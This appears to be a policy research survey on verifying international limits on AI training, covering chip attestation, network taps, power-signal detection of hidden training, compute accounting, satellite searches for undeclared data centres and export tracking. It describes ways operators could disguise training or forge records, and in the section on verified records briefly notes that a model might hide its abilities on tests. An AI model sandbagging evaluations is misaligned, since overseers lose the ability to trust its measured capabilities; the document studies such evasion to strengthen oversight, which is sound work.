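Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a way to check training that many later plans have borrowed from. (Chinchilla is a language model from 2022 that took about 6 × 10²³ FLOP to train.) It works like this:

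1. Governments keep a directory of who owns each AI chip, starting at the factory.
2. At random moments, the chip's firmware, its built-in control software, pauses the chip and copies the model weights in its memory to the operator's storage. It also computes a hash, a short code that acts as a fingerprint of those weights, and saves it where the operator can't change it.
3. The developer keeps a training record, which contains the settings, the training data in order, and copies of the model from various points in the run. It gives inspectors hashes of this record, so it can't alter the record later without their noticing.
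4. Inspectors choose chips at random, check their serial numbers, look for signs of tampering and read the saved fingerprints.
5. The developer loads the full record into a trusted cluster, a small group of computers that both sides have checked and that has no connection to the outside world.
6. The cluster repeats short segments of the training, each from one saved copy of the model to the next. If the results are close to the developer's copies, the record is probably genuine.
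7. The cluster checks the record against the rules, for example by adding up the operations, and tells inspectors only the result.

The fingerprints must be taken at random times because a developer who knew the schedule could load innocuous weights beforehand. Each chip holds only part of a large model, but that part contains millions of numbers, which a different training run is extremely unlikely to reproduce.

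#### How many chips to inspect

Suppose a developer owns 100,000 H100s and secretly uses some of them for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in 30 days. At Shavit's round figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per chip, the run needs at least 3,860 chips, or 3.9 per cent of the total. Shavit assumes that a chip saves a fingerprint every ten days on average, so about 95 per cent of those chips would save at least one during the month. Each random inspection therefore has a 3.7 per cent chance of finding evidence, and 62 inspections have a 90 per cent chance:

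1 − (1 − 0.037)⁶² = 0.90

Fingerprints taken before a run crosses the legal limit can't prove a violation, because the developer could have stopped the run at that point. Shavit therefore claims this detection rate only for runs of at least twice the limit.

Shavit considered a world with 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. Catching a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP within a month of its end, with 90 per cent probability, would take about 232,000 chip inspections a year. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, this would require 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. But the number of inspectors needed grows in proportion to the world's computing power, and lowering the threshold to 10²⁴ FLOP would require ten times as many.

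#### Forged records

Shavit assumes that the most dangerous models will continue to need large training runs and that governments can track nearly all the relevant chips. Hundreds of thousands of chips sold by 2023 lacked the necessary security features. Inspectors also had no simple way to tell AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling, so some chips would have to be exempt at first.

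The hardest unsolved problem is forgery. A developer that has broken the rules knows how the real run went, and might be willing to spend as much again to forge a record that looks legal and ends in the same weights. Researchers have already defeated early versions of the rerun test.

Some forgeries are easy to prevent. A developer might present one long training run as several short ones, each starting where the last ended. Inspectors could stop this by requiring every run to start from random numbers generated by a published method, so that they can reproduce the numbers and check them. They could also require developers to submit hashes of the settings and training data before the run begins. These hashes are much less useful for reinforcement learning, in which the model produces much of its training data during the run.

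### How many random checks are enough

The same arithmetic applies to chips, training segments and a model's answers to customers. If a fraction *f* of the items break a rule and inspectors check *n* at random, the probability of finding at least one is:

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

With 1 per cent of items breaking the rule and 300 checks, this gives 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent.

| Share of items that break the rule | Checks for a 95 per cent chance of finding one |
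|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 299 |
| 0.1 per cent | 2,995 |
| 0.01 per cent | 29,956 |

The total number of items hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample, so inspectors need no more checks at a huge data centre than at a medium-sized one if the same percentage of items are violations. But the operator must hand over its hashes before it learns which items the inspectors will pick. Inspectors must also recognise the violations they examine. If they overlook half of them, 300 checks have only a 78 per cent chance of detecting a violation.

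Inspectors can rerun only a limited number of segments because each rerun takes a lot of computing power. Repeating 20 of a run's 1,000 segments takes about 2 per cent of the original computing power. That would have an 88 per cent chance of exposing a record in which 10 per cent of the segments were false, but only an 18 per cent chance if 1 per cent were false.

### Reruns that do not match exactly

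Rerunning a computation can give a slightly different result even when nobody has cheated, because computers round numbers and so the order of addition matters. Suppose a machine keeps four digits. Adding 0.4 to 1,000 gives 1,000 after rounding, and adding another 0.4 still gives 1,000. If the machine adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and the total rounds to 1,001. An AI chip may add numbers in a different order each time, and the differences grow over many training steps.

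Shavit's inspectors would accept a result within a set distance of the original. A wide margin makes forgery easier, while a narrow one leads to false accusations. Rerunning shorter segments reduces the problem, but the developer then has to store more copies of the model, each of which may take up terabytes.

Checking a finished model's answers is easier. *DiFR* (2025) describes a test in which a trusted copy of the model uses the same random seed (the starting number for its random choices) as the operator's, and inspectors compare the two outputs word by word. The test could almost always detect whether an operator had substituted a cheaper version that used 4-bit numbers, using at most 300 tokens of output. *LLM-42* (2026) corrects differences caused by rounding. Its system generates text at normal speed, repeats the calculation in a fixed order, and corrects any mismatch before the user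 sees the answer. Inspectors could use methods like these to check an operator's claim that its chips spent the month answering customers.

### Six layers of evidence

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent kinds of evidence about sites that use thousands of chips for months. Any one of them could in principle verify compliance by itself if fully developed. The last column of the table gives an example of how another kind of evidence could make up for each weakness.

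| Layer | What it could reveal | Main weakness | Help from another layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | The software and models on the chip | The chip maker may have built in a secret way round them | Taps or sensors from a different manufacturer |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | The strongest versions need new hardware beside the chips | Power sensors, which suit existing sites |
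| Power meters and similar sensors | How hard the chips worked, and in what pattern | They don't identify the model | Reruns of the declared work |
| Whistleblowers | Secret projects and orders to falsify records | The few people who know may be loyal | Devices that work without staff cooperation |
| Staff interviews | Accounts that contradict each other | Some people lie well | Chip records to compare with the answers |
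| National intelligence | Private messages and hidden plans | Other countries can't easily check the evidence | A joint inspection |

If three layers of verification each had a 60 per cent chance of exposing a violation, and their failures were unrelated, together they would have a 94 per cent chance. But their failures may well be related, because a government that frightens its engineers into silence weakens both whistleblowing and interviews. Three layers that all depend on people are therefore probably less effective than a mixture of people, chips and outside sensors.

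Inspectors could start interviews and whistleblower schemes with little preparation. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get round the technical layers until engineers make substantial progress.

#### Compute accounting

Inspectors can also audit how a data centre uses its computing time. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a version in which the operator lists what its chips did, inspectors verify a sample of the list, and the operator shows that too few chip-hours are left over for a forbidden run.

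An H100 at full 16-bit speed would need about 2.8 million hours to perform 10²⁵ FLOP. The table shows how much of a site's chip time, as a share of the total over 90 days, the operator could leave unexplained before it would be enough for a run of that size.

| H100s at the site | Chip-hours in 90 days | Largest unexplained share |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 6.5 million | 43 per cent |
| 10,000 | 21.6 million | 13 per cent |
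| 100,000 | 216 million | 1.3 per cent |

The largest sites therefore need by far the most accurate accounts. A developer could also save a half-trained model and resume training it the next quarter, so inspectors should add up unexplained hours over a longer period. Over a full year, the 10,000-chip site could leave only about 3 per cent of its hours unexplained.

An operator might also exaggerate how long its legal work took. Suppose it declares 10 million chip-hours for a job and says the chips ran at 20 per cent of full speed. If they really ran at 40 per cent, the job needed only 5 million chip-hours, and the other 5 million were free for something else. Inspectors therefore need a good estimate of how efficiently each job could have run, which Baker and colleagues list as an open research problem. They also need a rule for calculations that chips repeat, because developers sometimes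 have chips do this to save memory.

### Evidence from the chip

Attestation could replace some visits by inspectors. The manufacturer gives each chip a secret key and publishes a matching public one. When the chip starts up, it computes a hash of the software it is loading. An inspector then sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs that number together with the hash. The inspector uses the public key to check that the reply is new and came from a genuine chip, and the hash to identify the software the chip loaded.

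The same training program can produce a small legal model or an enormous illegal one, so knowing the software isn't enough. The approved software would also have to log the amount of computation and the model's fingerprints. An owner with unlimited time alone with a chip may still be able to extract its key and use it to sign false statements. Shavit proposes physically inspecting some chips, since most such attacks leave damage that is very hard to hide.

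#### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding a second processor, called a guarantee processor, between the AI chip and everything outside it. It could read all the data and instructions that pass in and out. A sealed enclosure around both processors would erase their secret keys if anyone tried to open it, and could also destroy the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses.

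These processors could combine their records and sign a simple statement, for example that a model took less than a certain number of FLOP to train, without revealing the exact number or anything about the model's design. They could also enforce licensing by blocking any job above a set size unless the operator had a valid licence. Engineers could change the rules through software updates, perhaps required every three months, and a chip that missed one would stop working.

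Whoever controls the updates could then switch off other people's AI. Petrie and colleagues suggest requiring several major countries to approve any change to the rules, or using the devices only to report. Devices that only report can't stop a forbidden run by themselves, but they seem much easier for rival governments to accept.

They expect a full version to take several years. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version in under two years and fit it to existing chips. Leading AI chips already offer some of the technology, called "confidential computing", which encrypts data so that even the machine's owner can't read it. But in 2025 it did not yet work for jobs spread across several GPUs, such as frontier training.

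*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* compares three ways to count a chip's operations. Designers could scatter 10,000 small security blocks across the chip, which would use less than 1 per cent of an H100's transistors but leave each block physically exposed. They could enclose a guarantee processor, which is easier to protect but creates a single point of failure. Or they could adapt the counters that chips already have for finding programming faults, which is cheapest but also easiest to cheat. The existing counters might be good enough for licensing cooperative companies domestically, but not for a treaty between rivals.

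### Evidence from outside the chip

#### Network taps

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) presents a design for a device that would hash everything passing through the cables between a data centre and the outside world. Inspectors would receive only the hashes, and the operator would keep the data. Inspectors could later pick hashes at random and ask the operator to produce the matching data in a secure cluster, which would rerun the work.

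An operator could try to smuggle out a secret model by varying the timing of data packets or filling unused fields in their headers. The device would even out the timing and overwrite those fields with random numbers that both sides helped generate. A passive splitter on the optical cable would let the operator see everything sent to the inspectors and confirm that it was only hashes.

Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months. At the edge of a data centre, the device makes it hard to get the results of forbidden training out, but it doesn't prevent the training. A developer could still use the model inside the same building, perhaps to help design its successor. Taps between the chips would help with this, but guards would still have to stop people from carrying out storage drives.

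#### Power and other physical signals

In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* pointed out that nobody had published false-alarm rates for detecting training from power use. Several researchers have since measured how well physical signals reveal training, including when operators disguise it.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used a classifier based on readings that Nvidia chips already provide, such as power, temperature and memory use. They recorded 1,404 jobs on nine types of GPU and tried 20 families of methods for disguising training. An operator who controls the software could falsify the readings the classifier depends on.

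An inspector's own sensor avoids that problem. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of one H200 chip. They could recognise training mainly by the moment when the chip updates the model's weights. They also tried four ways of disguising training, which slowed it by 28 to 69 per cent. The best one updated only a small set of added weights and mixed these updates with ordinary use of the model.

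Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, also measured the current to one H200, but trained the detector only on recordings of permitted work. The detector raised an alarm at anything that looked different, so it needed no examples of cheating. It detected all 188 periods of training hidden among ordinary use in the test, typically within three seconds.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tried to detect training from simulated readings of a single power meter covering a whole site. Large training runs alternate between calculation and communication about once a second, which makes the site's power use rise and fall in a regular rhythm.

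| Study | Signal | Training without disguise | Hardest disguise in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Built-in readings from nine GPU types | 98.2 per cent of all jobs classified correctly, with 3.1 per cent false alarms | 43 per cent detected |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current to one H200 | 97 per cent of all jobs classified correctly | 48 to 88 per cent detected, or at least 98 per cent with an extra rule |
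| Kimpson | Current to one H200 | At least 99.9 per cent of five-second windows detected | At least 99.9 per cent detected, if the reference recordings were sound |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated power of a whole site | At least 96 per cent of five-minute windows detected, with 1 per cent false alarms | As few as 27 per cent of windows, but at least 87 per cent of runs over a day |

These results are promising, but a real site has far more chips. Kimpson's detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work on one chip. At the same rate, a site with 100,000 chips would produce over 11,000 false alarms an hour. That rate is uncertain because it is based on a single alarm. Inspectors could also ignore alarms unless thousands of chips raised them together, as would happen in a large training run. Nobody has yet shown that this works at a full-sized site.

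An operator could also spoil the reference recordings. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to about 28 minutes of recordings used to set the alarm level, the detector completely missed one kind of hidden training and gave no sign that anything was wrong. It still recognised ordinary training, so testing it with that wouldn't have revealed the fault. Inspectors should therefore control the chips while they make the recordings.

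The best way to hide training from the whole-site meter was to vary the amount of work in each training step. In small experiments, this took 93 to 267 per cent more computing power to reach the same result. If the same were true of a 10²⁵ FLOP run, it would raise the cost from about $14 million to between $27 million and $51 million, at $2 per chip-hour. The extra cost might discourage a start-up but would do little to deter a government.

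Licensed developers train models legally every day, and inspectors can't tell an approved run from a forbidden one by its power use. Power readings are most useful at sites whose operators claim only to serve customers, and as a check on the totals in compute accounts. Reinforcement learning will probably be harder to spot because it looks much like serving users.

### What is ready

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates 20 mechanisms on a four-step scale. "Currently deployable" means that working systems or prototypes exist, and "near-term" that only engineering remains. Below these are mechanisms that require research and those that are speculative. Its ratings for monitoring were:

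| Mechanism | Rating in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Cloud companies' usage and billing records | Currently deployable |
| Classifying jobs as training or other work | Currently deployable with cooperative operators, near-term with dishonest ones |
| Customer identity checks | Near-term |
| Power monitoring | Currently deployable for rough estimates, near-term for identifying AI work |
| Counting operations on the chip | Requires research |

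The experiments since April support the cautious half of the ratings for classification and power. They measured real hardware or tested disguises systematically, but most involved only a single chip, and some disguises still worked.

A treaty between rivals most needs counters on the chip, cryptographic proof of training, and hardware that enforces the rules, but these are the least developed mechanisms. The survey cites an estimate that on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become common. If chip companies started in January 2027, these mechanisms would become common between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

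Governments may not have to wait that long. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often replace missing technology. Inspectors could live near a data centre, count its chips, install cameras and follow the cables. They could also limit the connections between groups of chips so that, for example, 128 chips have fast links to each other but only a slow link to the rest of the site.

A link of 2 megabytes a second could carry about 10,000 tokens a second at 200 bytes each, which is more than enough for answering customers. But sending one full set of updates for a model with 200 billion weights, about 400 gigabytes, would take more than two days, and ordinary training needs many thousands of such exchanges. Working alone, the 128 chips would take about six years to perform 10²⁵ FLOP. Developers are learning to exchange less data during training, so the limit would need regular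 review.

Harack, Trager and colleagues are more pessimistic in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025). They think countries can't yet verify rules on data-centre computing but probably could after five years of serious effort. They assume rivals will want to protect even military and intelligence work during inspections, which rules out much of the access that Scher and Thiergart would use instead of technology. Two governments frightened enough to let inspectors in could start much sooner.

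Harack and colleagues favour devices outside the chip, which engineers might build and install after as little as several months of concentrated work. New features inside chips would take years to reach most data centres. Nobody knows which approach will be hardest to defeat, so governments should fund both and pay outside experts to attack the prototypes.

### Protecting secrets

Harack and colleagues propose that the countries build and guard a neutral data centre together, to keep developers' secrets from their rivals. The operator would load its encrypted records there, the inspectors would load their tests, and only the results would come out. Inspectors could also keep some tests secret so developers couldn't prepare for them.

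Test code that appears to look for forbidden data might also spy by reporting details of the model's design. Both sides should therefore be able to examine the code or limit what it can report. A yes-or-no answer reveals at most one bit, so 1,000 such answers reveal far less than a page of code. But a series of well-chosen questions could still uncover a valuable fact, such as the size of a model, so the agreement should limit how many questions inspectors may ask.

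Sensors can also leak secrets. Gargiulo and Kulp note that attackers have used physical signals from chips to recover the design of neural networks and even their weights. Inspectors can reduce this risk by recording less. Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier worked nearly as well when they cut the number of measurements by a factor of 256, and Kimpson and colleagues' whole-site meter needs only two readings a second.

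### Distrust of the chip maker

China has little reason to trust a security feature designed by Nvidia, and the United States would be just as suspicious of one from Huawei. A chip maker could help its own government by building in a hidden way to disable the logs or sign false statements. Harack and colleagues explain that nobody can inspect the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it.

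Inspectors could destroy a random sample of chips and compare it with the published design. Suppose a country has a million H100s, and a cheat needs 3,250 altered ones for a 90-day run of 10²⁵ FLOP. Inspectors would have to destroy about 920 chips to have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one altered chip. This would cost $29 million at roughly $31,000 each, a 2025 price derived from Scher and colleagues' figures. That is reasonable for a treaty, but inspectors would have to recognise a tiny alteration among a chip's 80 billion transistors.

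A simpler device, such as a network tap, is easier to trust. Two countries could make taps together in an older factory, using an open design, because taps don't need the newest manufacturing methods. Cankaya and colleagues propose avoiding any processor that both sides must trust. The operator and the inspectors would each rely on their own equipment, and both could observe what passes between the two. This seems the most promising approach for the United States and China, though it still requires both sides to watch the building.

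### From a verified record to a safe model

A perfect training record could show how many operations the training took, which data the developer used and how the finished model scored on a test, but it wouldn't prove that the model is safe. Baker and colleagues stress that governments need separate evidence that rules based on these facts reduce the danger.

The record is most useful for confirming a model's identity. Without it, a developer might submit a harmless model for testing and release a different one. By comparing fingerprints, inspectors can confirm that the model they tested is the one the training run produced and the one customers now use. They can also search the training data for material such as virus genomes, or for signs that the developer taught the model to do badly on tests. But a model might learn to hide its abilities without anyone intending it, and then the record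 might contain nothing obviously suspicious.

Misuse is even harder to recognise from computation. Petrie and colleagues point out that the chips do the same work whether a user wants to repair a system's flaws or exploit them.

Tests will probably improve after a model's release, so a treaty could require developers to leave an encrypted copy of each frontier model in the neutral data centre for several years. Inspectors could then run new tests on old models. If a model proved dangerous, the fingerprints would help them find the declared sites still running it.

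## Finding data centres that nobody has declared

Inspectors can check a site only if they know it exists. A government that wanted to train a forbidden model could leave one data centre off its declaration and let inspectors examine all the others. Investigators might find the missing one from the air, from electricity or sales records, or from a tip. Some of these methods work even if the government refuses to help (Koopmanschap and Barten; Baker and colleagues), but others depend on its cooperation.

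| Method | What it can reveal | Does the host country have to help? |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Cooling equipment, generators, power lines, heat | No |
| Aircraft and drones | The same things in finer detail | Yes, unless the flights are secret |
| Electricity records | A large load that hardly changes between day and night | Yes, because its power companies hold the records |
| Sales and ownership records | Who bought the chips, though often not where they are | Partly, because foreign suppliers hold some of the records |
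| Sensors on the ground | Vibration and noise from machinery | Usually, because they must be near the site |
| Intelligence agencies | Private messages, secret purchases | No |
| Whistleblowers | The site's location and purpose | Not strictly, but its help makes reporting much safer |

Ground sensors can confirm a suspicion about one building but can't search a country.

### What satellites show

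Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how a research group with no official powers finds large AI data centres. Its researchers begin with news reports, company announcements and databases. They then search satellite images for cooling equipment outside the building, a row of backup generators and an electrical substation, which together distinguish a data centre from a warehouse. After the *New York Times* reported that Amazon had data centres in Mississippi, the researchers searched images of Madison County and found freshly cleared land. They recognised the buildings because they matched an Amazon site in Indiana.

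Cooling equipment also gives a rough idea of a site's size. At one Google building in Omaha, the researchers counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW). A permit for the building gave almost exactly the same figure. But the researchers once estimated an impossible 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin because they had mistaken one kind of cooler for another. Amazon's standard building can hold tens of thousands of chips but has no obvious fans outside.

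Some satellites can photograph heat. *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* describes an image of a Bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, a town whose largest mine uses about 700 MW. The image locates escaping heat to within 3.5 metres. However, Bitcoin mines and AI data centres both turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so investigators would need other evidence to tell them apart.

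By 3 December 2026, Epoch AI had catalogued sites with an estimated 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, though the true share could be from 30 to 79 per cent. A year earlier its estimate was 15 per cent, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. Most of the rest is missing because Epoch AI gives priority to the largest sites, covers the United States better than other countries, and generally leaves out data centres that opened before 2024, not because it is secret. Epoch AI also warns that it may never hear of some sites below 100 MW, even when nobody is hiding them.

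### Why small sites look ordinary

Koopmanschap and Barten asked how detection changes as a site shrinks from 100,000 H100-equivalents to 100. They use a round figure of 1 MW per 1,000 H100-equivalents. The last column of the table assumes that the owner isn't trying to hide the site.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment | Similar users of electricity | Can physical methods find it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
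| 100,000 | 100 MW | Very large arrays | Smelters, the largest Bitcoin mines | Yes |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Factories, Bitcoin mines, large hospital campuses | Mostly |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, cold stores | Much less reliably |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Millions of businesses | Hardly ever |

A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents looks odd because it needs a lot of cooling, yet the chips fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43 per cent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, but only 3 per cent of smaller ones do. A row of tall cooling towers beside a small building is therefore worth investigating.

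Cooling towers are economical only above about 5 to 10 MW. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents would normally use air-cooled chillers, long metal boxes that also sit on the roofs of supermarkets and offices. A data centre with 100 H100-equivalents fits inside a 12-metre container and uses a type of air conditioning found on 43 per cent of American commercial buildings.

Electricity use also becomes less distinctive as data centres get smaller. Most businesses use much less power at night, while a data centre's use stays nearly flat. At 10 MW, investigators would still have to rule out paper mills, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines (US officials have identified 137 such mines). At 0.1 MW, any business with large refrigerators could look similar.

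Looking for buildings where both cooling and electricity use are unusual should shorten the list of suspects, since a building with strange electricity bills may have unremarkable cooling. But a hospital has both chillers and a steady electricity load, so some innocent buildings would remain on the list. Scher and colleagues point out that electricity data is generally less sensitive than other intelligence, so governments could share it more easily.

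#### The evidence for a 10 MW limit

The limit comes mainly from a program that Joshua Clymer wrote in 2025 to recognise data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the program identified every data centre above 10 MW in its test and missed all four below that size, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW.

Four sites are too few to establish much. Even if the program could detect half of all small sites, it would miss all four about 6 per cent of the time. The largest site it missed was 3.2 MW, so the test doesn't show whether it can detect sites between 3.2 and 10 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their limit rests on this one analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better.

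Searching a whole country is also harder than recognising a data centre in a test. Suppose a country has a million commercial buildings and ten undeclared data centres above 10 MW. Even if the program found all ten and wrongly flagged only one ordinary building in 1,000, inspectors would have about 1,010 buildings to check. A treaty organisation could manage that, but if the program wrongly flagged one ordinary building in 100, there would be about 10,000 to check.

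### Counting the missing chips

Investigators can also start from the chips and ask who has them. In April, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) announced public estimates of who owns AI chips, and Koopmanschap and Barten used these to work out how many chips a hidden site might contain.

| Owner | AI chips |
|---|---|
| Companies that Epoch AI could identify | 15.7 million |
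| Chinese owners, counted as one group | 1.12 million |
| All others | 3.36 million |
| Total | 20.2 million |

Subtracting the first row from the total leaves 4.5 million chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of these too, because the owners include smaller companies that are already known. They conclude that roughly a million chips are unaccounted for, and treat this as an approximate upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. The reduction from 4.5 million to one million is their judgement, since nobody has traced the other 3.5 million.

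The missing million could easily have innocent explanations. Epoch AI's *FAQ* lists smaller cloud companies, research laboratories, and businesses that buy their own chips among the owners in the "other" group. One of the cloud companies, CoreWeave, has 850 MW of data centres. Some chips may not be in use yet, because Epoch AI generally counts a chip when its maker delivers it to the first customer, often a server builder, and installation can take months.

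The total of 20.2 million chips is an estimate. An error of 5 per cent would change it by about a million chips, which could account for some or all of the gap.

A hidden cluster could also be larger than a million chips. Investigators can know which company owns a chip without knowing where it is, and Epoch AI's ownership figures don't record which country each chip is in. A company that owns some of the 15.7 million chips could keep some of them at an undeclared site, perhaps on its government's orders.

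Koopmanschap and Barten also write that Epoch AI had located sites holding 15 per cent of the 20.2 million chips, which would be about 3 million. But Epoch AI's percentage measured computing capacity, and newer chips have more capacity each, so the actual number of chips was probably different. For the same reason, the newer figure of 46 per cent can't be converted into a number of chips. It is also a share of a later and larger world total.

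Governments could improve on these estimates quickly by requiring owners to declare their chips. Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle together control about two thirds of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI. All five are American, so the US government could get most of the information without a treaty. Scher and colleagues add that even secret government projects have probably bought chips through traceable channels at some point.

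### Whistleblowers and spies

A hidden data centre needs people to build, supply and maintain it and to train models there, and any of them might notice something suspicious. Baker and colleagues counted 287 contributors named by OpenAI for GPT-4 and 1,254 named by Google for its first Gemini models. The companies' lists probably leave out builders, maintenance staff and suppliers.

Suppose each person who knows about a secret project has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, and they decide independently:

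| People who know | Chance of at least one report in a year |
|---|---|
| 10 | 10 per cent |
| 100 | 63 per cent |
| 287 | 94 per cent |

A government would try to reduce both numbers by choosing a few loyal people and watching them closely. Their decisions wouldn't be independent either, because one arrest could frighten everyone else.

Inspectors can make it safer for employees to report undeclared data centres. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors regularly meet employees in person, so that nobody stands out by asking for a meeting. Employees could also see parts of their employer's declaration in confidence, because a technician can't report that a building was left out without knowing what was declared. Rewards and anonymous reporting would help too. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* proposes guaranteeing the safety of researchers who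 come forward.

Automation is weakening this method. If AI systems do most of the engineering, a secret project needs fewer people. Baker and colleagues raise the possibility of requiring these systems to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A government could remove that behaviour, but the people who did so would know about the project and could report it.

Intelligence agencies can look for undeclared data centres without the host country's permission. The IAEA has often learned of nuclear violations from national intelligence agencies, according to Baker and colleagues. Smaller countries could rely partly on the United States and China to watch each other, since each has a strong reason to catch the other cheating.

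#### If the owner is hiding the site

Deliberate concealment weakens every physical method. Koopmanschap and Barten think it would be difficult to hide 100,000 H100-equivalents, but they can't completely rule out a hidden site of that size, and they are even less confident about ruling out one with 10,000. There is little public research on the question.

Hiding a data centre usually costs more than building it openly and involves more contractors. Baker and colleagues see satellites as useful even when they can be fooled, because fooling them involves more people who might report the site. A data centre also needs many specialised parts besides chips, whose suppliers may keep records of buyers.

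### What this means for a licensing threshold

A site just under 10 MW could do a lot of training before anyone noticed it. With 10,000 H100s running at 40 per cent of their top 16-bit speed for 90 days, the total would be:

10,000 × (9.89 × 10¹⁴) × 0.4 × 7,776,000 = 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This is three times the level at which several proposals would require a training licence.

| H100s at an undeclared site | Time for 10²⁵ FLOP | Time for 10²⁶ FLOP |
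|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 years | 80 years |
| 1,000 | 290 days | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 29 days | 290 days |
| 100,000 | 3 days | 29 days |

With satellites alone, a government could not hope to enforce a threshold below about 10²⁶ FLOP. Even enforcing that threshold assumes that the owner doesn't conceal the data centre and won't wait ten months for the computation to finish. The proposed hardware limits, which start at 16 H100s, are far too low to enforce by satellite, so governments would have to rely on chip records and informants.

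As chips become more efficient, a site at the 10 MW detection limit will also hold more computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Google's Omaha site has 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 MW, or about 8,400 for every 10 MW. It projects 904,000 on 395 MW for the third quarter of 2028, or about 22,900 for every 10 MW. A site that satellites could barely detect would then train a model nearly three times as fast as it could today, even without better algorithms.

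According to an article in War on the Rocks, the 1963 nuclear test ban left out underground tests, which would have required intrusive inspections. An AI treaty could likewise cover only training runs large enough to detect, but smaller runs may become dangerous as algorithms improve. A lower threshold could be worthwhile even if some violations went undetected, because honest companies would obey it and governments could punish violators exposed by whistleblowers. However, countries shouldn't assume that everyone is complying just because satellites have found nothing.

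### How records of new chips help

Scher and Thiergart would put more effort into tracking chips than into searching for secret data centres. Developers can increasingly spread one training run across many small data centres, so finding the largest ones may not be enough. Chips come from a few factories, where inspectors can count them.

If every new chip goes into a monitored site, the hidden stock can't grow. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that governments would then need to search only for chips that were already missing when the agreement began. With a list of serial numbers, investigators would know how many were left to find.

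Suppose a million chips are missing at the start and a tenth of those still working fail each year. After two years, 810,000 would still work, and the owner would have trouble replacing the ones that failed. But if algorithms became three times as efficient each year, those 810,000 chips could do work that would have needed 7.3 million at the start. Good records make the search easier, but the chips that remain hidden become more dangerous as algorithms improve, so investigators should do most of their searching in the first year or two.

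## Tracking licensed chips across borders

Most chips in an undeclared data centre would probably have been bought in recorded, apparently lawful sales and later diverted to a place, owner or use that the export licence did not allow. Diversion is hard to catch because US controls mostly apply to the sale, and nobody routinely checks where a chip ends up.

### From Nvidia to the data centre

Suppose a cloud company in Malaysia wants 2,000 Nvidia chips. It might buy them from Nvidia or from a server builder such as Dell or Super Micro. The server builder might also sell them to a distributor, which sells them to the cloud company through a reseller. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) say there are only a few major distributors but many small resellers around the world.

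| Company | What it can easily find out | Duty under US export law |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Who its direct customers are | Check those customers and follow up warning signs |
| Server builder | Who ordered the servers | The same |
| Distributor | Which reseller is buying | The same |
| Reseller | Who claims to be the final user | The same, even if the reseller is foreign |
| Data centre | Where the chips are | Obey the licence, though most sites need not keep an inventory log |

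Nvidia and the server builders have less responsibility for chips after the first resale. They are responsible for what a reseller does only if they had "knowledge" that it meant to divert the chips. Under the export regulations, knowledge includes being aware that diversion is highly probable, and officials can infer it if a company deliberately avoids the facts. Avellar and Grunewald explain that a "red flag" in a transaction creates a duty to inquire. A company also may not "self-blind", for example by telling its sales staff to discourage customers from saying what they want the chips for.

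For example, a reseller might order 2,000 H100s for a building with a half-megawatt power supply. The chips need about 2.5 megawatts, so the seller has to ask about the difference. If the reseller produces a contract for a larger supply, the sale can probably go ahead. If the seller asks nothing and the chips turn up in Shenzhen, prosecutors can argue that the seller chose not to know. But if an order looked ordinary, the seller has probably done nothing wrong.

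A company several sales away from the final user sees few red flags, so a long supply chain protects it from liability. Foreign resellers are also liable, and the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can fine them. But the Justice Department may need another country to extradite a person before it can try them, and BIS may need that country's help to read the reseller's records.

A licence could instead require the first exporter to report the chips' location for several years after the sale. The exporter would then have a reason to choose its resellers carefully, but it would need a reliable way to check where the chips are.

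### How many chips go missing

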